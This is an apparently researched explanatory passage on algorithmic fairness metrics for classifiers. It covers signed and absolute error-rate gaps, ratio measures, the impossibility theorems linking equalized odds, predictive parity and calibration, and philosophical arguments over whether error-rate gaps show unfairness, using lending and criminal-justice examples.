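Authors sometimes leave readers to infer which prediction counts as "positive". *Access Denied* (2025), a study of what data auditors need, subtracts the privileged group's rate from the underprivileged group's. In a criminal justice example, it takes a negative gap in positive predictions to mean that the system labels Black defendants as future reoffenders more often. That is correct only if "positive" means a prediction that the person will not reoffend.

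*Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) reverses the subtraction for some metrics so that a higher value always means a greater disadvantage for the comparison group. The two error-rate gaps then become −a and −b, whichever label is coded as positive. However, the TPR gap still describes reliable borrowers under one coding and defaulters under the other.

Exchanging the groups reverses the signs of a, b, AOD and the balanced accuracy gap, and leaves the unsigned metrics unchanged. If an analyst swaps both the groups and the positive label by mistake, EOD becomes b but AOD keeps its original value, so checking AOD would not reveal the mistake.

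The choice of groups matters more if software acts on it. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examined a correction method for early warning systems that treats the smallest group as the unprivileged one. In 20 runs with different random seeds, correcting for residency changed 706 predictions each time, always in the same direction. This consistency isn't evidence that the method helped the right people, because the direction depended only on group size.

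### Signed and absolute values

The most obvious reason to keep the sign is to show the direction of a gap. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (2021), which compares fairness metrics for language software, recommends using at least one signed metric for this reason, although only two of the 15 metrics in one of its comparisons were signed. In its tests, a sentiment classifier rated texts mentioning cisgender people as less positive than texts mentioning other groups, and readers who saw only an absolute value might well have assumed the opposite.

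A sign can also show that an intervention has reversed a gap. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* trained a small neural network to predict who had a high income, then retrained it with a limit on the difference in favourable predictions between men and women. With women as the unprivileged group, the average EOD went from −8.7 percentage points to +8.7, a change that an absolute value would have hidden. The gap reversed because the TPR rose by 6.2 points for women and fell by 11.2 for men, a relative shift of 17.4 points, about twice the original gap. Readers need each group's TPR to see that most of this shift came from men losing correct favourable predictions, because the signed EOD doesn't show it.

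Signs are also useful when averaging over repeated runs. If one run gives an EOD of +0.05 and another gives −0.05, the signed mean is 0 and the mean absolute value is 0.05. The signed mean indicates that the training method doesn't consistently favour either group. The absolute mean reflects the gap that each model still has, which matters because an applicant faces one model, not the average of several. The signed mean should therefore be reported with a measure of spread. With a logistic regression in the same income experiment, EOD averaged +3.0 points over three runs after the researchers imposed the limit, but the standard deviation was 4.4 points, so even the direction of the gap was uncertain. In small samples, absolute values also tend to overstate the true gap, as *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows for a range of disparity measures.

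The main argument for absolute values is that they prevent a and b from cancelling. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for example, measures equalized odds by the larger of |a| and |b|, which is zero only if the criterion holds. To prevent cancellation in AOD, the analyst has to take the absolute values of a and b before averaging, because an AOD that is already zero stays zero when its absolute value is taken. *Software Engineering for Fairness* (2019) explains how to read positive and negative values, then takes the absolute values of its finished metrics. For AOD, this loses the direction and still allows cancellation.

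Absolute values are also convenient with more than two groups, where no single subtraction covers every comparison. Yu and colleagues replace EOD with the highest TPR minus the lowest. For AOD, they add each group's TPR and FPR, then take half the difference between the highest and lowest sums. Both results are at least zero and need no privileged group. The AOD version can still be zero when equalized odds fails, as in the cancellation example, where the sum is 0.90 in both groups. An analyst can avoid this problem and keep the direction of each difference by choosing one reference group and reporting a and b for each of the others.

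On balance, a and b should be reported separately, with their signs. All four summary numbers can be calculated from them, and the reader can see which of the four patterns applies, which neither AOD alone nor the unsigned metrics can show. One of the Fairlearn developers similarly advised calculating the two error rates as separate metrics so that any trade-off between them is visible.

### Differences and ratios

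The analysis so far has relied on subtraction, which treats a gap between 0.02 and 0.01 the same as a gap between 0.52 and 0.51. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) question this in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*. In their example, a model wrongly labels 2% of Black people and 1% of white people as likely to reoffend. The positive label is the harmful one here. The difference is only 0.01, which might pass as fair, but Black people are twice as likely to be wrongly labeled.

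Yeh and colleagues measure unfairness by ratio as 1 minus the smaller rate divided by the larger, which gives 0.5 in this example. This equals the difference divided by the larger rate:

ratio measure = difference ÷ larger rate

A rate can't exceed 1, so the ratio measure is never smaller than the difference. If an auditor caps the ratio measure at 0.1, the difference can't exceed 0.1 either. But a small difference doesn't guarantee a small ratio measure. With a difference of 0.01, the ratio measure is 0.01 if the rates are 1.00 and 0.99, but 1 if they are 0.01 and 0.

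To see how much this matters, Yeh and colleagues drew 1.5 million random logistic regression models for each of several settings. When the models had no access to the group attribute, differences in TPR and FPR were naturally small, but the ratio measure still ranged from 0 to 1. A limit on the difference may therefore be easy to meet without making a model much fairer. They also asked five teams that had used differences in training why they did so, and all five answered that earlier work had used them. Yeh and colleagues recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences, though their analysis covers only two groups at a time.

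*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) instead recommends measures based on differences. It found that ratio measures were very sensitive to unequal group sizes and to the share of positive outcomes, which made them hard to interpret correctly.

Another weakness of ratios is that they depend on whether the analyst counts approvals or refusals. For reliable borrowers in the lending example, the ratio measure is 0.20 for approvals (74% against 93%) but 0.72 for refusals (26% against 7%). The difference is 0.188 either way. Ratios are more informative when the error is rare and serious, as with a false label of "likely to reoffend", but differences convert directly into numbers of people. A difference of 0.188 means about 19 more refusals for every 100 reliable borrowers. Readers can calculate both measures if a report gives each group's TPR and FPR.

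## Fairness measures that cannot all be satisfied at once

A bank can bring both EOD and AOD to zero and still fail other fairness tests. If the groups have different base rates, some of these failures are unavoidable, whatever prediction method the bank uses. Equalized odds conflicts with both demographic parity, which compares approval rates, and predictive parity. Predictive parity holds if both groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of approved applicants who would repay. Both conflicts can be proved with little more than the definitions.

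### Predictive parity

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The bank approves N × p × TPR people who would repay and N × (1 − p) × FPR people who would default. The number of bad loans per good loan is therefore (1 − p) × FPR ÷ (p × TPR). It is also (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, because PPV is the share of loans that are good. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for FPR gives

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR

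Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of tools that predict reoffending. It holds for any classifier that approves at least one reliable borrower. When the groups' base rates differ, the factor p ÷ (1 − p) differs too. If the groups also have the same TPR and PPV, their FPRs must differ unless the bank makes no bad loans.

Suppose a bank has 2,000 applicants in each group, and 50% of the privileged group would repay but only 30% of the unprivileged group would. The bank achieves a TPR of 0.7 and a PPV of 0.8 in both groups.

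| | Privileged group | Unprivileged group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 1,000 | 600 |
| Would default | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Reliable borrowers approved | 700 | 420 |
| Defaulters approved | 175 | 105 |
| TPR | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| PPV | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| FPR | 0.175 | 0.075 |

EOD is 0, the FPR gap is −0.10 and AOD is −0.05. Because TPR and PPV are equal in both groups, the base rates alone determine AOD's sign. If the groups exchanged base rates, AOD would be +0.05. Under the usual reading rule, a negative AOD means a higher benefit for the privileged group, but here the classifier separates reliable borrowers from defaulters better in the unprivileged group, where balanced accuracy is 0.05 higher.

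The identity also rules out one of the four sign patterns, a negative EOD with a positive FPR gap, when the unprivileged group has the lower base rate and predictive parity holds with a PPV below 1. Under these conditions, an EOD of zero or less always comes with a negative FPR gap, and so with a negative AOD.

The bank could instead satisfy equalized odds by approving 245 of the unprivileged group's defaulters, which would raise that group's FPR to 0.175. Its PPV would then fall to 0.63, so 37% of loans in that group would go to defaulters, compared with 20% in the privileged group. An AOD of zero is a weaker requirement than equalized odds and can coexist with predictive parity. For example, if the unprivileged group had a TPR of 0.79 and an FPR of 0.085, both groups would have a PPV of 0.8, and the EOD of +0.09 and FPR gap of −0.09 would average to zero.

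Equalized odds and predictive parity can both hold if the groups have equal base rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that, for a yes-or-no classifier that approves somebody, they can otherwise both hold only if the TPR is 0, or if the PPV is 1 and the FPR is 0. The second case doesn't require perfect prediction, although people often summarize the result that way. For example, if a bank approved 40% of the borrowers in each group who would repay and none who would default, both criteria would hold even though the bank rejected the other 60% of reliable borrowers.

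### Demographic parity

A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. Under equalized odds both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's leaves

approval gap = (unprivileged base rate − privileged base rate) × (TPR − FPR)

If the base rates differ, this is zero only when TPR equals FPR, which means that creditworthiness does not affect an applicant's chance of approval.

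McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, points out that if a classifier satisfies equalized odds and is better than chance but imperfect, approval rates differ in the same direction as base rates, but by less. The difference in approval rates equals the difference in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR, which lies between 0 and 1 for such a classifier. With a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.175, a 20-point difference in base rates becomes a 10.5-point difference in approval rates.

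McNamara also proves a version of the result for rates that match only approximately. If each group's TPR and FPR are within 5% of the overall values, the TPRs lie between 0.665 and 0.735, and the approval gap in the example is between about 7 and 14 points. Demographic parity becomes possible only if the rates can differ from the overall values by about 14%.

The formula from *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* splits the approval gap into parts due to TPR, FPR and base rates, even when equalized odds doesn't hold. If the unprivileged group has the lower base rate and the classifier is better than chance for the privileged group, the base-rate part is negative. Demographic parity requires the three parts to sum to zero, so EOD, the FPR gap or both must be positive. This is consistent with the positive EOD that Hardt and colleagues found under demographic parity in their credit-score study,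 and with the sign change in the income experiment described earlier.

Demographic parity alone does not determine the sign of EOD, however. The examples from *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* in which AOD is zero and EOD takes any value from −1 to +1 also satisfy demographic parity exactly. Those examples assume equal base rates, but EOD can also span the full range under demographic parity when the base rates are unequal and add up to no more than 1, such as 0.5 and 0.3. The range shrinks when they add up to more than 1. For the base rates of 0.70 and 0.54 in the original lending example, it runs from about −0.66 to +0.66, so demographic parity still allows a large gap in either direction. If the groups have equal base rates and equal FPRs, the approval gap equals the base rate times EOD, so the two must have the same sign.

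### Which combinations are possible

Equal opportunity constrains only the TPR, so the bank can still adjust the FPRs to satisfy either predictive parity or demographic parity as well. The table uses base rates of 0.5 for the privileged group and 0.3 for the unprivileged group. The equal opportunity examples use a TPR of 0.7 in both groups and an FPR of 0.175 in the privileged group. In the example that combines predictive parity with demographic parity, the bank approves 30% of each group with a PPV of 0.8.

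| Criteria combined | Possible with unequal base rates? | EOD in the example | FPR gap | AOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity and predictive parity | Yes | 0 | −0.100 | −0.050 |
| Equal opportunity and demographic parity | Yes | 0 | +0.150 | +0.075 |
| Predictive parity and demographic parity | Yes | +0.320 | −0.034 | +0.143 |
| Equalized odds and predictive parity | Only with no true positives or no false positives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
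| Equalized odds and demographic parity | Only if TPR equals FPR | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two equal opportunity examples have the same base rates and the same true positive rates, but AOD is negative in the example that also meets predictive parity and positive in the one that also meets demographic parity. When EOD is zero, AOD may therefore mainly reflect which other criterion the bank chose to meet.

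Equal opportunity, predictive parity and demographic parity can't all hold at once if the groups have different shares of reliable borrowers and the bank approves any reliable borrowers. Equal approval rates and equal PPVs mean that approved reliable borrowers make up the same share of each group. The TPR is therefore higher in the group with the smaller share of reliable borrowers, because the bank approves a larger fraction of them.

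A combination that is arithmetically possible may be hard to achieve. Equal opportunity with predictive parity requires a lower FPR at the same TPR in the group with the lower base rate, so the classifier must separate the two kinds of applicant better in that group. If the bank's score has the same ROC curve for both groups, changing the thresholds can't produce this difference. The bank would have to worsen its predictions for the other group, for instance by adding randomness.

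Predictive parity also leaves out the people the bank refused. A stricter criterion, sufficiency, adds the requirement that refused applicants would repay at the same rate in both groups. Smola and Smola show that sufficiency is incompatible with demographic parity whenever base rates differ. A group's base rate is the average of the repayment rates among its approved and refused applicants, weighted by each set's share of the group. Sufficiency makes those repayment rates equal across groups and demographic parity makes the shares equal, so the base rates must be equal too.

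Sufficiency and equalized odds can hold together only if every prediction is correct. The cautious bank that approved 40% of reliable borrowers does not satisfy sufficiency. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, about 38% of the people it refused in the privileged group would have repaid, compared with 20% in the unprivileged group.

### Calibrated scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for numerical scores. They considered three conditions:

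- Calibration within groups: of the people with a score of 0.6, 60% would repay, and likewise for every other score in each group.
- Balance for the positive class: people who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who would default have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend equal TPRs and equal FPRs to scores. The theorem states that all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

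The proof takes a few lines. Calibration implies that a group's average score equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of people who would default and y the average score of people who would repay. By the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups, so each group must satisfy

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the equations are 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3. Their only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every defaulter scores 0 and every reliable borrower scores 1. Any other pair of unequal base rates gives the same solution. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and have many solutions.

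The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women than in men. Unless the test is perfect, its estimates must be skewed for at least one sex, or its average score must differ between healthy men and healthy women or between male and female carriers.

Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but they don't guarantee that a useful score will satisfy them. The simplest solution gives everyone the base rate as their score, so the bank can't use it to distinguish between individuals. The most accurate calibrated score uses all the available information, and if it is unbalanced, any balanced alternative is less accurate. If people with identical records must also get identical scores, determining whether an informative solution exists is NP-complete,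 so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

An analyst can also equalise base rates by resampling the data, but this changes the dataset without changing the people it describes. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues that did this with hiring data. The result seemed to reach parity on traditional measures, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% using data from an audit study.

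Kleinberg and colleagues left open when a score can satisfy calibration and only one of the balance conditions. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) showed that a bank can keep calibration and equalise one error rate, but only by making its score less informative for the group whose outcomes it predicts better.

Suppose the bank's scores are calibrated and have these averages:

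| | Privileged group | Unprivileged group | Privileged group after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Average score of people who would repay | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Average score of people who would default | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

Suppose the bank can't improve its predictions for the unprivileged group. To equalise the scores of people who would repay, it picks a random 27% of privileged applicants, discards what it knows about them and gives each a score of 0.5, the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated because half of these people would repay. The gap between the groups closes for people who would repay, but widens from −0.08 to −0.16 for those who would default. The average of the two gaps, a score-based version of AOD, remains −0.08. It stays exactly the same only because the privileged group's base rate is 0.5, but the example shows that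 AOD can stay the same even when both gaps change.

Pleiss and colleagues prove that, if the original scores can't be improved, no calibrated method can equalise the chosen error rate with fewer errors than theirs. They still object to their own solution because it makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other, and because it places that burden on people chosen at random. They also generalise the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues by showing that, if base rates differ, a calibrated score that equalises two different weighted combinations of the error rates must be perfect.

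Sometimes even one error rate can't be equalised. The better-predicted group's score can't be made less informative than giving every member the group's base rate. If the other group's error rate is higher than that would produce, no solution exists. Pleiss and colleagues found this when they tried to equalise false positives between Black and white defendants, using criminal records in which "will reoffend" was the positive label. On income data, they could equalise false negatives between women and men, but the gap in false positives widened.

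The method changed little in a third test, on heart disease in middle-aged adults and seniors. That test equalised a weighted measure of error, in which a missed diagnosis counted three times as much as a false alarm, and the two groups' values were already close. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to seek a compromise.

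### Approximate satisfaction

These theorems are mostly about exact equality, which auditors seldom demand. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that this makes the conflicts much less serious in practice. A small tolerance can indeed make a difference. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, consider this classifier:

| | Privileged group | Unprivileged group | Gap |
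|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| FPR | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.05 |
| PPV | 0.84 | 0.80 | −0.04 |

An auditor who allows differences of up to 5 percentage points would pass it on both equalized odds and predictive parity.

Bell and colleagues counted such solutions with a program that varied each rate in steps of 0.01 and listed the combinations of TPR, FPR and PPV that satisfy the identity in both groups, for base rates from 0.01 to 0.99. The total rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. These totals depend on the step size, but comparing them is still informative. At a tolerance of 5 points, solutions were plentiful when the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points. They were most common when both base rates were near 50%, and somewhat more common when the PPV was high.

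They also derived a formula for a related set of criteria, equal TPRs, FPRs and overall accuracy. With unequal base rates, exact equality on all three requires the share of reliable borrowers refused to equal the share of defaulters approved. A tolerance widens this condition from a line to a band. If d is the difference in base rates and g is the tolerance, the fraction of all possible pairs of error rates that fall in the band is

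4g ÷ d − 4g² ÷ d²

For a 20-point difference in base rates, this is 75% with a tolerance of 5 points and 19% with a tolerance of 1 point. (The formula applies while g is no more than half of d.)

The researchers then looked for solutions in five real datasets, covering exam results, school performance, loans, diabetes and US census data. They used 16 prediction tasks, which gave 32 combinations of a task with an attribute such as sex or race. For each combination, they used an optimisation program to try to select a given number of people so that TPR, FPR and PPV were nearly equal across groups, without lowering the PPV, which they capped at 70% in the main results. In 29 of the 32 combinations, this was possible for at least one number of selections.

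Unequal base rates made solutions harder to find when the outcome was rare. The program found no solution for a German exam with base rates of 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. It found solutions for a census task on travel time, where the racial groups' base rates differed by slightly more but lay between 49% and 69%.

The experiment shows that suitable selections exist, but it does not establish that a bank could make them, because the program chose people using their true outcomes. A real classifier has to predict those outcomes from other information. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a model remains an open problem.

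Small selections can also pass too easily. Suppose the bank approves 4% of each group with a PPV of 0.8. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the TPRs are 6.4% and 10.7%, and the FPRs are 1.6% and 1.1%. Demographic parity holds exactly and every gap is under 5 points, but reliable borrowers in the second group are 1.67 times as likely to get a loan as those in the first. Bell and colleagues attribute the success of small selections to their higher PPV, but gaps between small rates are also almost bound to be small. For women and men in the diabetes data, whose base rates were 90% and 45%, the program found solutions only when it selected 5% to 10% of people.

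Early theorems set only loose limits on when fairness measures can be approximately satisfied together. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if their three conditions hold approximately, the base rates must be approximately equal or the predictions approximately perfect. With a relative tolerance of 5%, the proof guarantees only that the base rates are within 0.32 of each other or that reliable borrowers have an average score of at least 0.68. Base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 differ by only 0.2, so the theorem does not restrict the score in that case.

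Smola and Smola give tighter bounds. If a score is calibrated and the average scores of reliable borrowers and of defaulters each differ between groups by at most 0.05, then

average distance between score and outcome ≤ 0.05 ÷ difference in base rates

in each group, where the outcome is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. For base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the limit is 0.25. Giving everyone their group's base rate would produce average distances of 0.50 and 0.42, so the score has to be considerably more informative than that. If the base rates differ by only 0.1, the limit is 0.5 and any calibrated score meets it. This agrees with the conclusion of Bell and colleagues that differences of up to about 10 points are usually manageable at a tolerance of 5 points, although they studied PPV rather than calibration.

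A second bound covers demographic parity and equalized odds. For a yes-or-no classifier and either group's TPR and FPR,

difference in base rates × |TPR − FPR| ≤ |approval gap| + equalized odds difference

The equalized odds difference is the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps between groups, ignoring signs. The statistical parity difference is the gap in selection rates. If the groups' base rates differ by 0.2 and the TPR exceeds the FPR by 0.5 in each group, the absolute values of these two measures must add up to at least 0.10 (0.2 × 0.5). A bank using the model can divide this amount between the two measures but can't reduce it without making the predictions less informative.

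Smola and Smola tested how much information is lost by requiring exact equalized odds, using three datasets on income and reoffending, each split in ten ways. In all 30 cases, the best rule with equal error rates separated the two outcomes in the harder-to-predict group as well as any threshold on the score could. The whole loss fell on the group that was easier to predict.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) uses work by Bell and colleagues to argue that theoretical conflicts between fairness measures often overstate the trade-offs in practice. That seems right when base rates differ modestly. But Smola and Smola's main theorem describes a problem that tolerances can't solve. If the groups' data differ at all, a classifier can satisfy any finite list of such criteria and still differ between groups on another, even when the base rates are equal.

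## Whether an error-rate gap shows that a group is treated unfairly

When fairness criteria conflict, a bank can look for a compromise between them. Some researchers instead argue that not all the criteria concern fairness, and they mainly dispute the error-rate criteria behind EOD and AOD. They say a bank can hold every applicant to the same standard and still get a negative EOD or AOD. Their opponents answer that such a gap in error rates is evidence of unfairness, or even wrong in itself.

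Much of this debate concerns criminal courts, where "will reoffend" is usually the positive label. A false positive is then a detained defendant who would not have reoffended, so a group with a higher false positive rate under that labeling has a lower TPR and a negative EOD in this report.

### The objection from differing risk distributions

Suppose a bank has a good estimate of each applicant's chance of repaying and knows how high that chance must be for a loan to be worth making. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that the bank should usually approve everyone above that threshold and refuse everyone below it, because this treats people with similar risks similarly.

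Error rates are a poor test of whether a bank follows this policy. They average over all applicants, including those far from the threshold, so they depend on how risk is distributed within a group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Take a calibrated score with three values, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and a bank that approves everyone above 0.5. Each group has 100 applicants.

| | Privileged group | Unprivileged group |
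|---|---|---|
| Score 0.9 (approved) | 60 people, 54 would repay | 20 people, 18 would repay |
| Score 0.6 (approved) | 20 people, 12 would repay | 20 people, 12 would repay |
| Score 0.2 (refused) | 20 people, 4 would repay | 60 people, 12 would repay |
| TPR | 66/70 = 0.943 | 30/42 = 0.714 |
| FPR | 14/30 = 0.467 | 10/58 = 0.172 |
| PPV | 66/80 = 0.825 | 30/40 = 0.750 |

EOD is −0.23, the FPR gap is −0.29 and AOD is −0.26. The threshold is 0.5 for everyone, so two applicants with the same score always get the same decision, even though the usual reading of these negative values is that the privileged group benefits more. Comparing PPVs could wrongly suggest the opposite, that the unprivileged group is treated leniently, because its approved borrowers default more often.

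To bring EOD to zero by approving more unprivileged applicants, the bank would have to lend to 48 of the 60 who have a score of 0.2. About 38 of those 48 would default. The bank would still refuse all 20 privileged applicants with the same score.

Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same problem in data from Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. They supposed that a court should detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending. The least harmful way to give defendants who would not reoffend violently the same chance of detention in both groups would be to detain white defendants with at least a 17% risk and black defendants with at least a 31% risk. (The paper swaps these two figures, but its conclusion that white defendants would face too strict a threshold only makes sense in this order.) Black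 communities could also suffer if the people released under the laxer threshold mostly harmed their own neighbours.

Despite the gap, the predictions were no worse for black defendants. The chance that a random reoffender had a higher risk score than a random non-reoffender was 0.76 among black defendants and 0.75 among white ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately blurred the scores of black defendants until the gap closed, by which point that group's figure had fallen to 0.57, where 0.5 is pure chance. The gap can also shrink when a group's situation gets worse. If police began arresting many low-risk black people for minor drug offences and courts released them before trial, a smaller share of the black defendants who would not reoffend would be detained, and EOD would move towards zero.

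The defence of a single threshold depends on the quality of the score. In the lending example, the bank could ignore everything it knows about individuals in the unprivileged group and give all 100 of them a score of 0.42, the group's base rate. The score would remain calibrated and the threshold would still be 0.5, but the bank would now refuse the whole group, including 20 people with a 90% chance of repaying. A calibration check would miss this problem, but EOD would fall from −0.23 to −0.94. Corbett-Davies and Goel raise the problem themselves and compare it to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in certain neighbourhoods.

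The threshold also has to reflect the right harms. Kasy (2024) objects in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of algorithmic bias are built on the decision maker's interests, such as profit, and treat bias as a failure to maximise them. He would rather study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that the best threshold for a bank may not be the best for society, and that different thresholds may be justified if errors harm one group more. They object to choosing thresholds merely to make error rates match.

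### Whether a group's error rate is anyone's risk

In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), the philosopher Robert Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. In his main example, a teacher grades papers from two class sections. Each paper deserves either an A or a B, and the teacher sometimes gives the wrong grade.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
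| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of Bs that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

If an A is the favourable label and section 2 is the unprivileged group, EOD is −0.30. The teacher gives an A to 20% of the B papers in each section, so the FPR gap is zero and AOD is −0.15.

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in section 1. Long replies that the teacher made a mistake about Filbert's paper but was not unfair to his section. Any B in either section has a 20% chance of being wrong, and that was Filbert's risk. The 40% is the error rate for the section's A papers as a whole.

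Long argues more generally that a higher false positive rate gives a group's members no reason to wish they belonged to the other group. They therefore have no complaint of unfair treatment based on the rate, and if nobody has a complaint, the difference in rates isn't enough to make the procedure unfair. In his variation on the example, the teacher grades section 1 more harshly and gives it 12 Bs, 3 of them wrong. Filbert should now prefer section 2, where 20% of Bs are wrong, compared with 25% in section 1, even though section 2 still has a higher false positive rate (40%) than section 1 (15%).

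Long also explains why equal rates seem fair. If a teacher knew which papers deserved an A but had too few As to give, a lottery with equal chances would be fair, and it would equalise the rates. But when the teacher doesn't know which papers deserve an A, Long argues, equal rates require different standards for people with the same evidence. This can hurt a disadvantaged group. If a government gave cash to defendants with a high risk of rearrest, and black defendants had the higher rearrest rate, equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money.

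Long's argument depends on a weak premise, that Filbert has no reason to prefer section 1. If every A paper had the same chance of a wrong grade, the false B rates would be about equal, so something must differ between the sections. Perhaps the A papers in section 2 look more like B papers. Then Filbert's paper would have got the same grade in either section, and Long is right that he has no reason to prefer section 1. Or perhaps the papers are equally easy to judge, but the teacher read section 2 late at night. Then Filbert faced a 40% risk of a wrong grade instead of 10%. Long rules out the second explanation by stipulating that the grading procedure is the same, but the counts are consistent with both. Also, 90% of the As given in section 1 are right, compared with only 60% in section 2, so an A from section 2 is weaker evidence of good work.

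Long allows that error rates can matter indirectly. If courts detain many harmless people from one community, each additional detention may harm that community more, which would justify a higher threshold for detaining its members. Unequal error rates can also be a sign of a miscalibrated score or underlying inequality.

### A fair predictor that fails the criteria

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for a clearly fair predictor and checks which fairness criteria it violates. In his example, each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The algorithm predicts heads if the labelled chance is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and no other method can be expected to predict as well.

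Suppose room A has 12 people whose coins have a 75% chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 12.5% chance, while room B has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. If the coins land exactly in these proportions, each room has 10 heads and 10 tails, so the base rates are equal. The TPR is 0.9 in room A and 0.6 in room B, and the FPR is 0.3 in room A and 0.4 in room B. With heads as the favourable label and room B as the unprivileged group, EOD is −0.30, the FPR gap is +0.10 and AOD is −0.10. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to even.

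The example violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, including demographic parity and predictive parity, and satisfies only calibration within groups. He concludes that none of those ten is necessary for a predictor to be fair to individuals with respect to their group. This goes further than the impossibility theorems, which show only that some criteria conflict when base rates differ.

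One reply is that predicting people differs from predicting coins. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a response by Hertweck, Viganò, Heitz and Loi, which argues that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label describes only that coin, whereas a credit score is usually based on how other people with similar records behaved. Hedden acknowledges that race and sex, unlike rooms, affect people's lives and have been grounds for oppression. But he needs only one fair case that violates a criterion to show that fairness doesn't always require it, so the reply works only if fairness demands more of predictions about people.

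Loi, Herlitz and Heidari hold that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects of benefit or harm. In the coin example, the verdict depends on which feature justifies the outcome. If people deserve a prize because their coin lands heads, those whose coins do so have a 90% chance of a correct prediction in room A and 60% in room B, which the principle counts as unfair. If they deserve it for holding a coin that favours heads, the algorithm classifies everyone correctly and there is no gap. For loans, the corresponding choice is whether the justifying feature is actually repaying or being likely to repay on the evidence.

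In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen questions the special status of calibration. He argues that in ordinary settings such as hiring, we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. If he is right, the coin example doesn't show that calibration is the one statistical test of fairness, since a criterion can survive a single example without being necessary for fairness.

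### Error rates as evidence

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends a more modest role for error rates. She thinks that predictive parity mainly concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, while how to treat that person also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. A juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should find him liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one, because convicting an innocent person is much worse than letting a guilty one go.

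Convicting black defendants on the civil standard of proof and white defendants on the criminal standard would plainly be discriminatory. Hellman argues that a difference between groups in the balance of false positives and false negatives can reflect the same double standard. She therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group.

In the lending example with three scores, the share of reliable borrowers refused divided by the share of defaulters approved is 0.12 in the privileged group and 1.66 in the unprivileged group. The bank appears to worry far less about turning away a reliable borrower if that borrower is unprivileged. AOD is the closest of the two metrics to this idea, because it compares the same balance by subtraction:

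AOD = ½ × [(defaulters approved − reliable borrowers refused) in the unprivileged group − the same difference in the privileged group]

where each quantity is a rate. In the example this is ½ × (−0.113 − 0.410) = −0.26. The two measures can disagree. In the earlier example with an AOD of zero, the ratio was 2 in the privileged group and 1.5 in the unprivileged group.

But the bank in the example has no double standard, and Hellman concedes the general point to Corbett-Davies and Goel. Equal treatment requires the same balance of errors for people about whom the evidence is equally strong, whereas error rates cover everyone in the group. She still sees two reasons to take a disparity seriously. First, it makes any inaccuracy in the data more serious, such as in arrest records that reflect policing as well as crime, and so justifies spending more to check the data. Second, even a decision based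 on accurate data may add to an earlier injustice, which Hellman calls "compounding injustice". For example, if people who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them penalizes them for what others did to them.

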